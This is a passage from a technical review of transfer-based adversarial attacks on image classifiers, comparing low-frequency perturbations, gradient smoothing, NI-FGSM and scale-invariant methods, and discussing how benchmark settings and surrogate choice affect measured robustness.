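They compared four masks on images 299 pixels wide. Each mask kept n × n frequencies, which were the lowest, the highest, those in the middle or a random selection, with the random results averaged over three draws. They tried n = 256, 128, 64 and 32, which keep about 73%, 18%, 5% and 1% of the coefficients. If a smaller search space were the cause, all four masks should have helped.

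The attacks used MI-FGSM on 1,000 images. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 16 and took one or ten steps, while targeted attacks had a budget of 32 and took ten. The undefended target was NASNet. The defended target was IncRes-v2ens, tested alone and behind the image-processing step of each of the top four defences in the 2017 competition. The fourth of these replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours.

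The tests differed in how much access the attacker had to the target. In the white-box tests, the adversarial examples were generated on the target itself. In the grey-box tests, they were generated on IncRes-v2ens without its image-processing step, then tested on it with the step in place. In the black-box tests, they were generated on one of four sources: Inc-v3 alone, three undefended networks together, Inc-v3adv alone, or three adversarially trained networks together.

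The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks in every setting, although they restrict the attacker just as much. Searching a smaller space is therefore not enough to explain the low-frequency mask's advantage. The result also counts against the idea that any restriction would help if it made the attack less dependent on the surrogate. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, produced the same trends as the low-frequency mask.

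Compared with unrestricted MI-FGSM, the low-frequency version depended on the target:

| Setting | Low-frequency attack compared with unrestricted MI-FGSM |
|---|---|
| White-box, IncRes-v2ens | better with one step and for targeted attacks; no better with ten untargeted steps |
| White-box, NASNet | worse |
| Grey-box, four image-processing defences | better by a large margin |
| Black-box, defended targets, untargeted | clearly better |
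| Black-box, defended targets, targeted | neither succeeds |
| Black-box, undefended surrogates to NASNet | no better |

In the grey-box test, low-frequency examples made on IncRes-v2ens fooled that model equally often with and without the denoiser that had won the 2017 defence track. In the black-box tests, the other image-processing steps also added almost no protection against low-frequency examples.

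Sharma, Ding and Brubaker argue that low-frequency attacks work better than unrestricted ones against defended models because adversarial training reduced vulnerability mainly at other frequencies. In their tests, defended models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. An unrestricted attack puts much of its effort into frequencies where the defence works, which a low-frequency attack avoids. The restriction does not help against undefended models, which are vulnerable at low and high frequencies alike.

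This account also fits the targeted attack from CAAD 2018. Smoothing greatly raised its success on NASNet, which is undefended. The 2019 finding that low frequencies bring no gain covers only cases where every model involved is undefended, and this attack's surrogates were Inc-v3 and four adversarially trained networks. Smoothing may have helped by steering the attack towards weaknesses that undefended and adversarially trained models share.

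Sharma, Ding and Brubaker could not say why the weakness remained. Resisting low-frequency changes may be intrinsically hard, or the training examples may rarely have contained them. With a budget of 8, they also attacked a CIFAR-10 model that Madry and colleagues had trained on multi-step examples. White-box success fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with only the lowest 4 × 4, and transfer from another adversarially trained model fell from 38.1% to 20.0%. They attribute the difference from ImageNet to CIFAR-10's small images, which are 32 pixels wide and lack a rich range of frequencies. But the model was also trained differently. Multi-step examples made on the model itself may have covered low frequencies that single-step examples from other networks missed. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

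### Low frequencies against JPEG and reduced colour depth

Guo and colleagues also found low frequencies useful in an attack that queries the target instead of using a surrogate. The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from a noise image that the target misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping each step only if the target still misclassifies the result. Guo and colleagues drew these random steps only from low frequencies. On an undefended ResNet-50, this reduced the median number of queries needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.001, a change of about 8 levels per value, from 4,020 to 1,128.

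They then put two defences in front of the classifier: JPEG compression at quality 75, and a reduction of each colour value to 3 bits. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency version brought the average error down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without using knowledge of the defence. Both defences mostly discard small, fine-grained changes, so a smooth perturbation passes through them.

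The gain on the undefended network seems compatible with Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's finding that low frequencies do not help there, because the two attacks search differently. A random search benefits when a larger share of the directions it tries are harmful, and Guo and colleagues found that random low-frequency noise fooled ResNet-50 far more often than ordinary noise of the same size. An attacker with a gradient already has a harmful direction. When Guo and colleagues gave the attacker full access to an undefended model, the attack still succeeded every time with the perturbation restricted to 1/64 of the frequencies, but the mean squared error rose from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵. The restriction therefore made the gradient attack less efficient, in line with the NASNet result.

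### Where the two explanations differ

A normally trained classifier behind an image-processing step is a useful test case. On Dong and colleagues' account, transforming the image changes the regions a model uses, so smoothing should help. If the weakness comes from adversarial training, the main gains should appear on adversarially trained models. Xiang and colleagues tested both kinds of target with IncRes-v2 as the surrogate. Each cell gives the success rate in percent without and then with the translation-invariant kernel:

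| Target | MI-FGSM | MI-DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | 34.5 → 46.7 | 54.7 → 60.9 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 5.1 → 33.7 | 8.6 → 35.0 |
| JPEG compression before Inc-v3 | 60.3 → 56.9 | 71.3 → 70.1 |
| Reduced colour depth before Inc-v3 | 44.6 → 45.5 | 58.1 → 53.3 |

Smoothing helped by as much as 29 points against the two adversarially trained models, but made no difference or did slightly worse against the two defences that only process the image. This favours the frequency explanation. These results need not conflict with the boundary attack's results on JPEG, because an ordinary transfer attack with a perturbation budget of 16 already works after compression most of the time.

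Dong and colleagues' results on JPEG suggest the opposite. With the same surrogate, smoothing raised MI-FGSM's success on their JPEG defence from 31.6% to 45.9%. Their success rate without smoothing was about half of Xiang and colleagues', so the classifier behind the filter was probably different, and perhaps harder to fool. The comparison will stay uncertain until someone tests the same filter in front of both kinds of classifier.

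The evidence from kernel shape is mixed. If smoothing helps because it removes high frequencies, a kernel that blurs more heavily might do better on adversarially trained models, even though it violates the principle that large shifts should count for less. Xiang and colleagues found this with Inc-v3 as the surrogate. Replacing Gaussian kernels with uniform ones raised success on the model with ensemble adversarial training from 39.2% to 52.3%, but lowered it on Inc-v4 from 69.3% to 48.5%. Success on the defended model also kept rising as the kernel grew beyond 15 × 15, while on most other targets it levelled off or fell. In Dong and colleagues' tests, however, the uniform kernel did worse on a defended model, fooling IncRes-v2ens 25.6% of the time compared with 37.4% for the Gaussian.

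Zou and colleagues also treat the kernel as a blur, but they see the lost detail as a drawback. Their attack combines larger random resizing at several scales with steps as large as the full perturbation budget, and it fooled six defences 93% of the time on average. If it succeeded because it restored detail to the gradient, the low-frequency account would need revising. But the attack changes several things at once, so the result is weak evidence against that account.

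Results on undefended targets conflict with the strict form of the frequency explanation. Dong and colleagues' smaller kernel raised success rates by 8 to 15 points on VGG-16 and the original ResNet-152, depending on the attack and the surrogate, although neither network was adversarially trained. Xiang and colleagues' kernels raised PGD's success on Inc-v4 by 16 points. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested only one undefended target. Their claim that low frequencies bring no gain between undefended models therefore probably holds for some pairs of networks and not for others. Perhaps networks share more of their low-frequency weaknesses than their high-frequency ones, and the advantage of low-frequency perturbations becomes large when the target differs enough from the surrogate.

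Low frequencies are still the better-supported explanation for the large gains on adversarially trained models, because the mask experiments varied frequency directly while holding the size of the search space fixed. No comparable experiment has varied the regions a model uses. The two ideas may also overlap. Dong and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues' finding that the gradients of adversarially trained models line up with what people see in an image, while those of ordinary models look noisy. Smoothing a noisy gradient could make it more like a defended model's gradient, which would improve transfer without changing the region.

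### Smooth perturbations are easier to see

Low-frequency perturbations can be more visible than unrestricted ones with the same ε. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker describe unrestricted perturbations at a budget of 16 as imperceptible, but found that people can see low-frequency ones at that budget when n is 128 or less. The subject of the image, such as a standing woman, is still recognizable. The L2 norm does not capture the difference either, since smoothing leaves it almost unchanged for FGSM.

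A low-frequency change is not necessarily visible. Guo and colleagues' white-box perturbations on ResNet-50 were restricted to 1/64 of the frequencies and remained imperceptible, but they changed values by only about 2 levels (root mean square). People notice a perturbation only when it is both smooth and fairly large, and transfer attacks on these defences normally use the whole perturbation budget.

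The translation-invariant kernel has the same side effect. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) reports that it often leaves noticeable textures, especially in smooth areas of an image. To reduce this, the paper varies the kernel with the image, using a nearly uniform kernel in rough areas, where texture is harder to see. The paper notes that the resulting operation is no longer translation-invariant.

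Sharma, Ding and Brubaker also concluded that a model relying on low-frequency components might be robust to changes that people cannot see, without the extra computation of adversarial training. They did not test such a model, which would need to withstand small, smooth perturbations like the ones that fooled ResNet-50.

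## What success against these models measures

TI-DIM, run on four ordinary surrogate models, fooled the three defended models about 80% of the time. In the same year, Lin, Song and colleagues raised this to more than 90% in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They added to TI-DIM a look-ahead step from optimisation and an average over scaled copies of the image.

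### A look-ahead step and five scaled copies

MI-FGSM computes each gradient at the current image, although the running total of past gradients already suggests where the image will go next. NI-FGSM, the version by Lin and colleagues, first moves a little way along that running total and computes the gradient there:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x̃ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x̃ₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

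The step still starts from xₜ. If the loss is about to start falling along the direction the attack has been following, the look-ahead gradient reflects this one step earlier.

As written, the look-ahead in the first formula hardly changes the image. The absolute values of each normalised gradient add up to 1 across 268,203 entries, so after nine steps the entries of the running total have an average absolute value of at most 9/268,203. With α = 1.6, the look-ahead shifts a pixel value by about 0.00005 levels on average. Dividing each gradient by its average absolute value instead of the sum would give an average shift of 1.6 levels after the first step. This choice changes the moves NI-FGSM makes but not those of MI-FGSM, where the sign function discards the scale. Lin and colleagues found that NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM for the same number of steps, between 4 and 16, so their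 program probably used the larger shift.

The second idea, the scale-invariant method (SIM), replaces the loss at one image with an average over m copies:

maximise (1/m) Σ J(x′/2ⁱ, y) over i from 0 to m − 1, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

"Scale" here refers to pixel values, not image size. With m = 5, the attacker divides every value by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The copies do not count equally. Writing G(z) for the gradient at the network's input, as before, the chain rule gives

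∇ₓJ(x/2ⁱ, y) = G(x/2ⁱ) / 2ⁱ

If G had the same length for all five copies, the original image would contribute 52% of the total weight and the faintest copy 3%.

To justify the method, Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2 and found that the average loss of four networks stayed about the same between 0.1 and 1.3. The faintest copy SIM uses, scaled by 1/16 (0.0625), lies outside that range. They did not know why the loss is so stable, but suggested that batch normalisation, which rescales the signal inside the network, may be responsible. As with small shifts of the image, a stable loss does not imply a stable gradient, and the method would gain nothing if all five gradients pointed the same way. But SIM computes each gradient exactly, so it does not need an approximation like the one behind the smoothing kernel. It needs five gradients per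 surrogate at every step, or 20 with four surrogates, compared with four for TI-DIM.

### Little room left in the test

Lin and colleagues attacked Inc-v3, Inc-v4, IncRes-v2 and a 101-layer ResNet together, with equal weights and a budget of 16. Adding the prefix SI-NI for the two new ideas, the success rates in percent were:

| Attack | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing (DIM) | 66.4 | 60.9 | 41.6 |
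| Smoothing (TIM) | 71.6 | 67.0 | 53.2 |
| TI-DIM | 85.2 | 80.2 | 73.3 |
| SI-NI-DIM | 88.2 | 85.1 | 69.7 |
| SI-NI-TIM | 93.2 | 90.1 | 84.5 |
| SI-NI-TI-DIM | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.3 |

The full combination failed on 4% to 10% of the examples, compared with 15% to 27% for TI-DIM. Smoothing still helped, especially on IncRes-v2ens, where it raised the success rate of SI-NI-DIM by almost 21 points. Random resizing added only three to six points once the other parts were in place.

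Most of the gain seems to come from the scaled copies. With Inc-v3 as the only surrogate, NI-FGSM fooled the three defended models 12.9%, 12.8% and 6.4% of the time, no more often than MI-FGSM did in other papers. Adding the five copies raised these rates to 31.6%, 30.0% and 17.4%.

The other defences did little better. SI-NI-TI-DIM succeeded 91% to 96% of the time against the three winners of the 2017 defence track, and about as often against two newer defences that compress the image before classifying it. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, was the most effective defence, but the attack still succeeded against it 71.4% of the time. The mathematical guarantee that comes with smoothing covers only perturbations much smaller than these.

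Success rates this high make the three models poor test cases for new attacks. At 96%, a sample of 1,000 images gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so the test could barely distinguish a real improvement from chance. Attacks that use a single surrogate leave more room for improvement. SI-NI-TI-DIM reached 61.5%, 56.9% and 40.7% from Inc-v3 alone.

### Three success rates for one attack

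Progress on these models is harder to measure across papers than within one. MI-FGSM, run on several surrogates, has three different success rates on Inc-v3ens3:

| | Dong and colleagues, 2017 | Xie and colleagues, 2018 | Dong and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, % | 37.6 | 22.8 | 50.5 |
| Surrogates | six, two of them defended | the same six | four, none defended |
| Budget ε | 16 | 15 | 16 |
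| Steps | 20 | about 19 | 10 |
| Step size | 0.8, from their formula ε/T | 1 | 1.6 |
| Images | 1,000 that all seven models classify correctly | a different set of 5,000 | 1,000 competition images, counting every misclassification |

The difference between the first two columns is the most puzzling. The surrogates are the same and the other settings are close, yet the success rates differ by 15 points. The rates for I-FGSM also differ, at 18.6% and 12.9%, so the cause is not specific to momentum. The perturbation budgets differ by only one level, which seems too little to explain the gap. The choice of images may matter more, since some photographs are much easier to make a model misclassify than others, but neither paper tests this.

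Comparing figures from different columns can therefore reverse a result. Random resizing raised the success rate by 22 points in the 2018 paper and by almost 16 in the 2019 paper. But it would appear to weaken the attack if MI-DI-FGSM's 44.6% from the 2018 paper were compared with MI-FGSM's 50.5% from the 2019 paper.

Success rates agree better between papers that use the same surrogates. With four undefended surrogates, random resizing reached 66.0% on Inc-v3ens3 in the 2019 tests and 66.4% in those by Lin and colleagues, although the transformation probabilities differed (0.7 and 0.5). Results for smoothing agreed less well, at 69.6% on IncRes-v2ens in the 2019 tests and only 53.2% in the later ones. Lin and colleagues used a 7 × 7 kernel throughout, which Dong and colleagues had used only for undefended targets, and this probably weakened the TI baselines on the defended models.

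Even one paper's settings can be ambiguous. Lin and colleagues give a perturbation budget ε of 16, a step size of 1.6 and T = 16 steps, but their algorithm sets the step size to ε/T, which would be 1. Someone repeating the experiment could take ten steps of 1.6, sixteen steps of 1, or sixteen steps of 1.6 with clipping. The choice matters because earlier experiments showed that step size and number of steps both affect transfer.

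Some differences between papers' tests never appear in their lists of settings. A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops an image before classifying it, but many papers skip this step when they test transfer. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) included it when testing I-FGSM examples made on a ResNet-50. The targets' average accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, so resizing and cropping undid about an eighth of the successes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two more differences. Some papers test examples with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. The standard ResNet weights in a popular software library have also changed over time, and the newer ones are more robust, so two papers can name the same target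 but attack different networks.

### The attacks under equal settings

Both papers benchmark many attacks using the same images, budget and number of steps. Li and colleagues ran more than 30 methods with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of 1/255. Their ten networks, which served as both surrogates and targets, included convolutional networks, transformers and a network with neither convolution nor attention. They chose 5,000 images that every target classified correctly, so an attack's success rate is 100% minus the target's accuracy on the attacked images.

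Momentum added little under these conditions. Averaged over all surrogates, I-FGSM succeeded 8.4% of the time, MI-FGSM 12.4% and NI-FGSM 12.2%. The variant by Wang, Lin and colleagues, which looks ahead along the previous step's gradient, also scored 12.4%, although it had beaten NI-FGSM by eight points on Inc-v4 in their own ten-step tests. The number of steps may explain the tie. Lin and colleagues found that NI-FGSM reaches a given success rate in fewer steps than MI-FGSM, but that speed gives no advantage after 100 steps.

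Combining the attacks had a much larger effect. The best combination succeeded 57.6% of the time, using random noise, random removal of parts of the perturbation, random resizing, random shifts and look-ahead momentum. Replacing look-ahead momentum with ordinary momentum changed the result by less than 0.1 points. Li and colleagues give detailed results for ten strong and ten weak combinations. All the strong ones include both resizing and shifting, and none of the weak ones include either.

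This benchmark applies a random shift to the image itself at each step. Li and colleagues used these shifts in place of the smoothing kernel because attacks using them transferred better. This fits the earlier finding that the kernel works as a blur rather than as a shortcut for averaging over shifts. Because they left out the kernel, their results don't measure how well smoothing works on defended models, where it had its largest gains.

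Wang, Ge and colleagues did test the kernel. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images, ten steps of 1.6 and a budget of 16/255, and built the transformation attacks on MI-FGSM. The first column below averages seven undefended targets, leaving out the surrogate. The second averages four defences: the denoiser that won in 2017, randomised smoothing, and two methods that use a generative or purifying network to clean the image. The third is an adversarially trained model. All figures are percentages, and they count every misclassified image, including those a target gets wrong without an attack:

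| Attack | Undefended | Four defences | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 19.6 | 20.8 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3 | 29.3 | 40.6 |
| NI-FGSM | 37.6 | 29.1 | 40.8 |
| Random resizing (DIM) | 50.9 | 37.3 | 41.4 |
| Smoothing (TIM) | 31.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| Scaled copies (SIM) | 48.5 | 35.5 | 40.8 |

Random resizing works best of the three original ideas on undefended models, where it raises momentum's success rate by almost 17 points. Smoothing lowers success on those models by three points but raises it by seven on the four defences, mostly because it helps against one that cleans images with a diffusion model. These opposite effects nearly cancel in an average over all targets, where smoothing reaches 38.8% and plain momentum 38.3%.

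### Unequal computation

The benchmarks also show why some newer attacks looked better than they were. Attacks that average gradients over many altered copies of an image use more computation per step than the attacks they are compared with. Variance tuning, a 2021 method, computes 20 extra gradients per step at images with added random noise, but its published comparisons are with attacks that compute one gradient per step. When Li and colleagues gave a plain baseline the same noise and the same number of gradients, it did better than variance tuning.

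They found the same for two other attacks. One, by Wang, Ren and colleagues, was based on their theory of interactions between pixel changes. The other used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a series of scaled images. Li and colleagues concluded that the averaging, rather than the idea each paper had proposed, was probably what made the attacks effective. This removes the first attack as evidence for the interaction theory but doesn't refute the theory, since smaller interactions could still go along with better transfer.

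The same question applies to the scaled copies in SIM, because Lin and colleagues compared five gradients per step with one and did not report TI-DIM's success with five random copies. Li and colleagues allowed every method one altered copy per step. Under that rule, scaling raised I-FGSM's success from 8.4% to 11.7%, but adding it to the best combination lowered success by slightly under a percentage point. They suggest that too many alterations at once may make the image unlike the surrogate's training data. Averaging over five copies may well be worth doing, but the jump from 80% to 93% on the defended models combines the benefits of scaling and more computation.

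Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several later gradient methods did worse than variance tuning, and that one attack based on Adam averaged 36.3%, against 38.3% for MI-FGSM. They also criticise papers that compare a new image transformation only with gradient methods, because transformations usually transfer better. Their own ranking equalises the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, so it still favours methods that compute more gradients per step. They ask that future papers report this number.

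Another remedy is to compare attacks by running time. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks and pointed out that a real attacker wants the most successes in a given time, however many steps that takes. When they gave each attack the same time, those with faster steps could take more of them, and some reached notably higher success rates. They also found papers that held older attacks to stricter assumptions about what the attacker knows than the new attack they were compared with. In one case, giving the older attack the same surrogate models reversed the paper's conclusion.

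The choice of surrogate matters just as much. Li and colleagues found that Inception v3, the usual surrogate in the papers from 2017 to 2019, was the weakest of the ten surrogates they tested, with an average success rate of 41% under their best combination. ViT-B, a transformer, reached 67%.

### Models that transferred examples rarely fool

The attacks differ much less in the last column of the table above than in the others. The adversarially trained model misclassified 39.7% of the I-FGSM examples and 41.7% of the examples made with smoothing. I-FGSM is a weak transfer attack that fooled the undefended models about half as often as the attack with smoothing did. Most of the 39.7% must therefore be images that the model misclassifies without any attack, and momentum, resizing and smoothing added almost nothing to its error at a budget of 16/255. Attacking four surrogates together raised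 the error only to 43.4%, although it raised the error of the 2017 denoiser from 17.9% to 63.0%.

This model uses the training method of Wong and colleagues, which generates single-step examples from a random start. The three defended models of 2017 were also trained on single-step examples, so the number of steps does not distinguish them from this model. A more useful distinction is whether training prevents strong white-box attacks from succeeding, and the training of the 2017 models did not prevent them.

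Li and colleagues tested three models that had already passed such a check. A ConvNeXt-B, a Swin-B and a hybrid of ViT-B with convolutional layers, all adversarially trained, came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, and had high accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes white-box ones. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets at a budget of 8/255, in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The surrogate was a ResNet-50, trained either normally or adversarially:

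| Attack and surrogate | Undefended targets | Three robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, normal surrogate | 87.8 | 95.6 |
| Best combination, normal surrogate | 35.7 | 94.2 |
| I-FGSM, adversarially trained surrogate | 47.5 | 91.8 |
| Best combination, adversarially trained surrogate | 43.0 | 86.4 |

The best combination lowered the accuracy of the undefended models by 52 points and that of the robust models by 1.4 points. No attack from a normally trained surrogate brought the robust models below 92% accuracy. On Inc-v3ens3, by contrast, adding both random resizing and smoothing raised MI-FGSM's success by 34 points. The three defended models faced a perturbation budget of 16 and the robust models a budget of 8, but the model from Wong and colleagues also resisted the same kinds of attack at 16.

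Li and colleagues attacked with shifted copies of images. Smoothing the gradient with a kernel might have done more damage, since it had worked much better than transformed copies on ensemble-adversarially-trained models. Results from Wang, Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference would be small, though, because their kernel improved on momentum by only about one point on the adversarially trained model.

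Changing the surrogate had a larger effect than changing the attack. Using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate raised the robust models' error from 5.8% to 13.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate and targets sharing a training method. Against undefended targets, the same surrogate was far better than the normal one with plain I-FGSM but worse with the best combination. At a budget of 16/255, it was better with both, leaving the undefended models with 9.7% accuracy, compared with 15.3% for the normal surrogate.

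For this surrogate, the combination improved on I-FGSM by about five points on both groups of targets. Jiang and Chen had found that random resizing usually weakens attacks from adversarially trained surrogates. Both results can be true, because resizing is only one of the combination's five parts and the others could have made up for its harm. Together they imply that a researcher should try a robust surrogate with and without the transformations before calling a robust model safe from transfer attacks.

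Some recent attacks do much better against the model from Wong and colleagues. One applies many random transformations and perturbations to the surrogate's input, and it raised the model's error to 60.9% in the tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues. Another retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images, and it raised the error to 70.8%. If the error under I-FGSM is close to the clean error, the second attack caused the model to misclassify about half of the images it had classified correctly. Testing only momentum, resizing and smoothing would have missed nearly all of these weaknesses.

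### What a low success rate leaves open

Consider the images that a model classifies correctly, and call an image vulnerable if any perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. A successful transferred example proves that one image is vulnerable. A failed one proves only that this particular perturbation does not work. It follows that

transfer success rate ≤ share of images that are vulnerable

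and the same holds for white-box attacks. Each attack gives a lower limit on vulnerability, and more attacks can only raise it.

Reporting only the best success rate from a set of attacks discards information about which images each attack fooled. If two attacks each fool 10% of the images, together they fool between 10% and 20%, depending on how much the two sets overlap. Tramèr and colleagues reported the highest of 20 error rates for each model. The share of images that at least one of the 20 attacks fooled would have been at least as high, and possibly much higher.

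Suya and colleagues name two things that decide whether a transferred example succeeds. The surrogate must resemble the target, at least in the decision boundaries that matter, and the attack must find perturbations that are not specific to the surrogate. A low success rate can come from a failure of either one, or from a target that has few vulnerable images. The transfer test cannot tell these apart, but a strong white-box attack often can, since it removes the surrogate from the problem:

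| Transferred examples | Strong white-box attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rarely succeed | rarely succeeds | The model may be robust at this budget |
| rarely succeed | usually succeeds | Many images are vulnerable, but the transfer attack misses them |
| usually succeed | rarely succeeds | The white-box attack is failing, probably because the gradient is misleading |
| usually succeed | usually succeeds | The model is not robust |

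The three defended models belonged in the second row when Tramèr and colleagues tested them. Iterative white-box attacks fooled them almost every time, while none of the 20 transferred attacks succeeded more than about 14% of the time. By 2019 the same models, unchanged, were in the fourth row. On Inc-v3ens3, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from about 14% in the original tests to 37.6% with MI-FGSM later in 2017, and to 96% with SI-NI-TI-DIM in 2019. The rise mostly reflects better attacks, and the white-box result had already shown how much room transferred attacks had to improve.

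The RobustBench models come closest to the first row, but the transfer figures overstate their robustness too. Their accuracy under the best combination fell from 94% to 86% when the attacker used a different surrogate, so 94% could not have been their accuracy against every perturbation of 8/255. A white-box attack at that budget would presumably lower it further. Their white-box results justify more confidence in them than in the three models from 2017, and the low transfer rates add only modestly to that confidence.

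A failed white-box attack also gives only a lower limit on a model's vulnerability. An attack with too few steps, or one that depends on a gradient the defence has distorted, can make a weak model look strong. Guidelines for white-box testing therefore recommend running attacks until they stop improving, and Suya and colleagues endorse these guidelines for black-box tests too.

### When a transfer test is the right test

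Transfer tests are a good measure of how often an attacker without access to the model would succeed. Suya and colleagues call this the hardest setting for an attacker, and give the example of someone writing malware to evade a victim's detection software. The attacker can send the program to the victim but cannot run the detector or see its output, and so has no gradient or feedback to use. A white-box success rate of 99% is a poor measure of the danger from such an attacker.

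An estimate of the danger from transfer attacks is only as reliable as the surrogates and attacks used to make it. It should use several different surrogates, including a robust one, and the strongest current attacks, each run with enough computing time. Even then, the usual tests, including the benchmark by Li and colleagues, favour the attacker, because the surrogates and the target are trained on the same images.

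Transfer tests are also useful when a white-box test is hard to run. JPEG compression rounds values, and random resizing changes the network's input each time, so gradients through these defences may be zero or unreliable. An attacker can instead compute the gradient on an ordinary surrogate. Transferred examples revealed the weakness of all three winning defences from 2017 without anyone having to differentiate them.

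The third row of the table lists another use for transferred examples, which is checking the white-box test itself. An attacker with full access to a model can always submit examples made on another network, so white-box attacks should never do worse than transferred ones at the same budget. When they do, something is wrong with the white-box attack or the gradient it uses. Tramèr and colleagues detected the masked gradients of Inc-v3adv this way. The check works even with a mediocre transfer attack, because a single such result shows that the white-box figure is too low. Finding no such result proves much less, since the transferred examples may be too weak to expose the problem.
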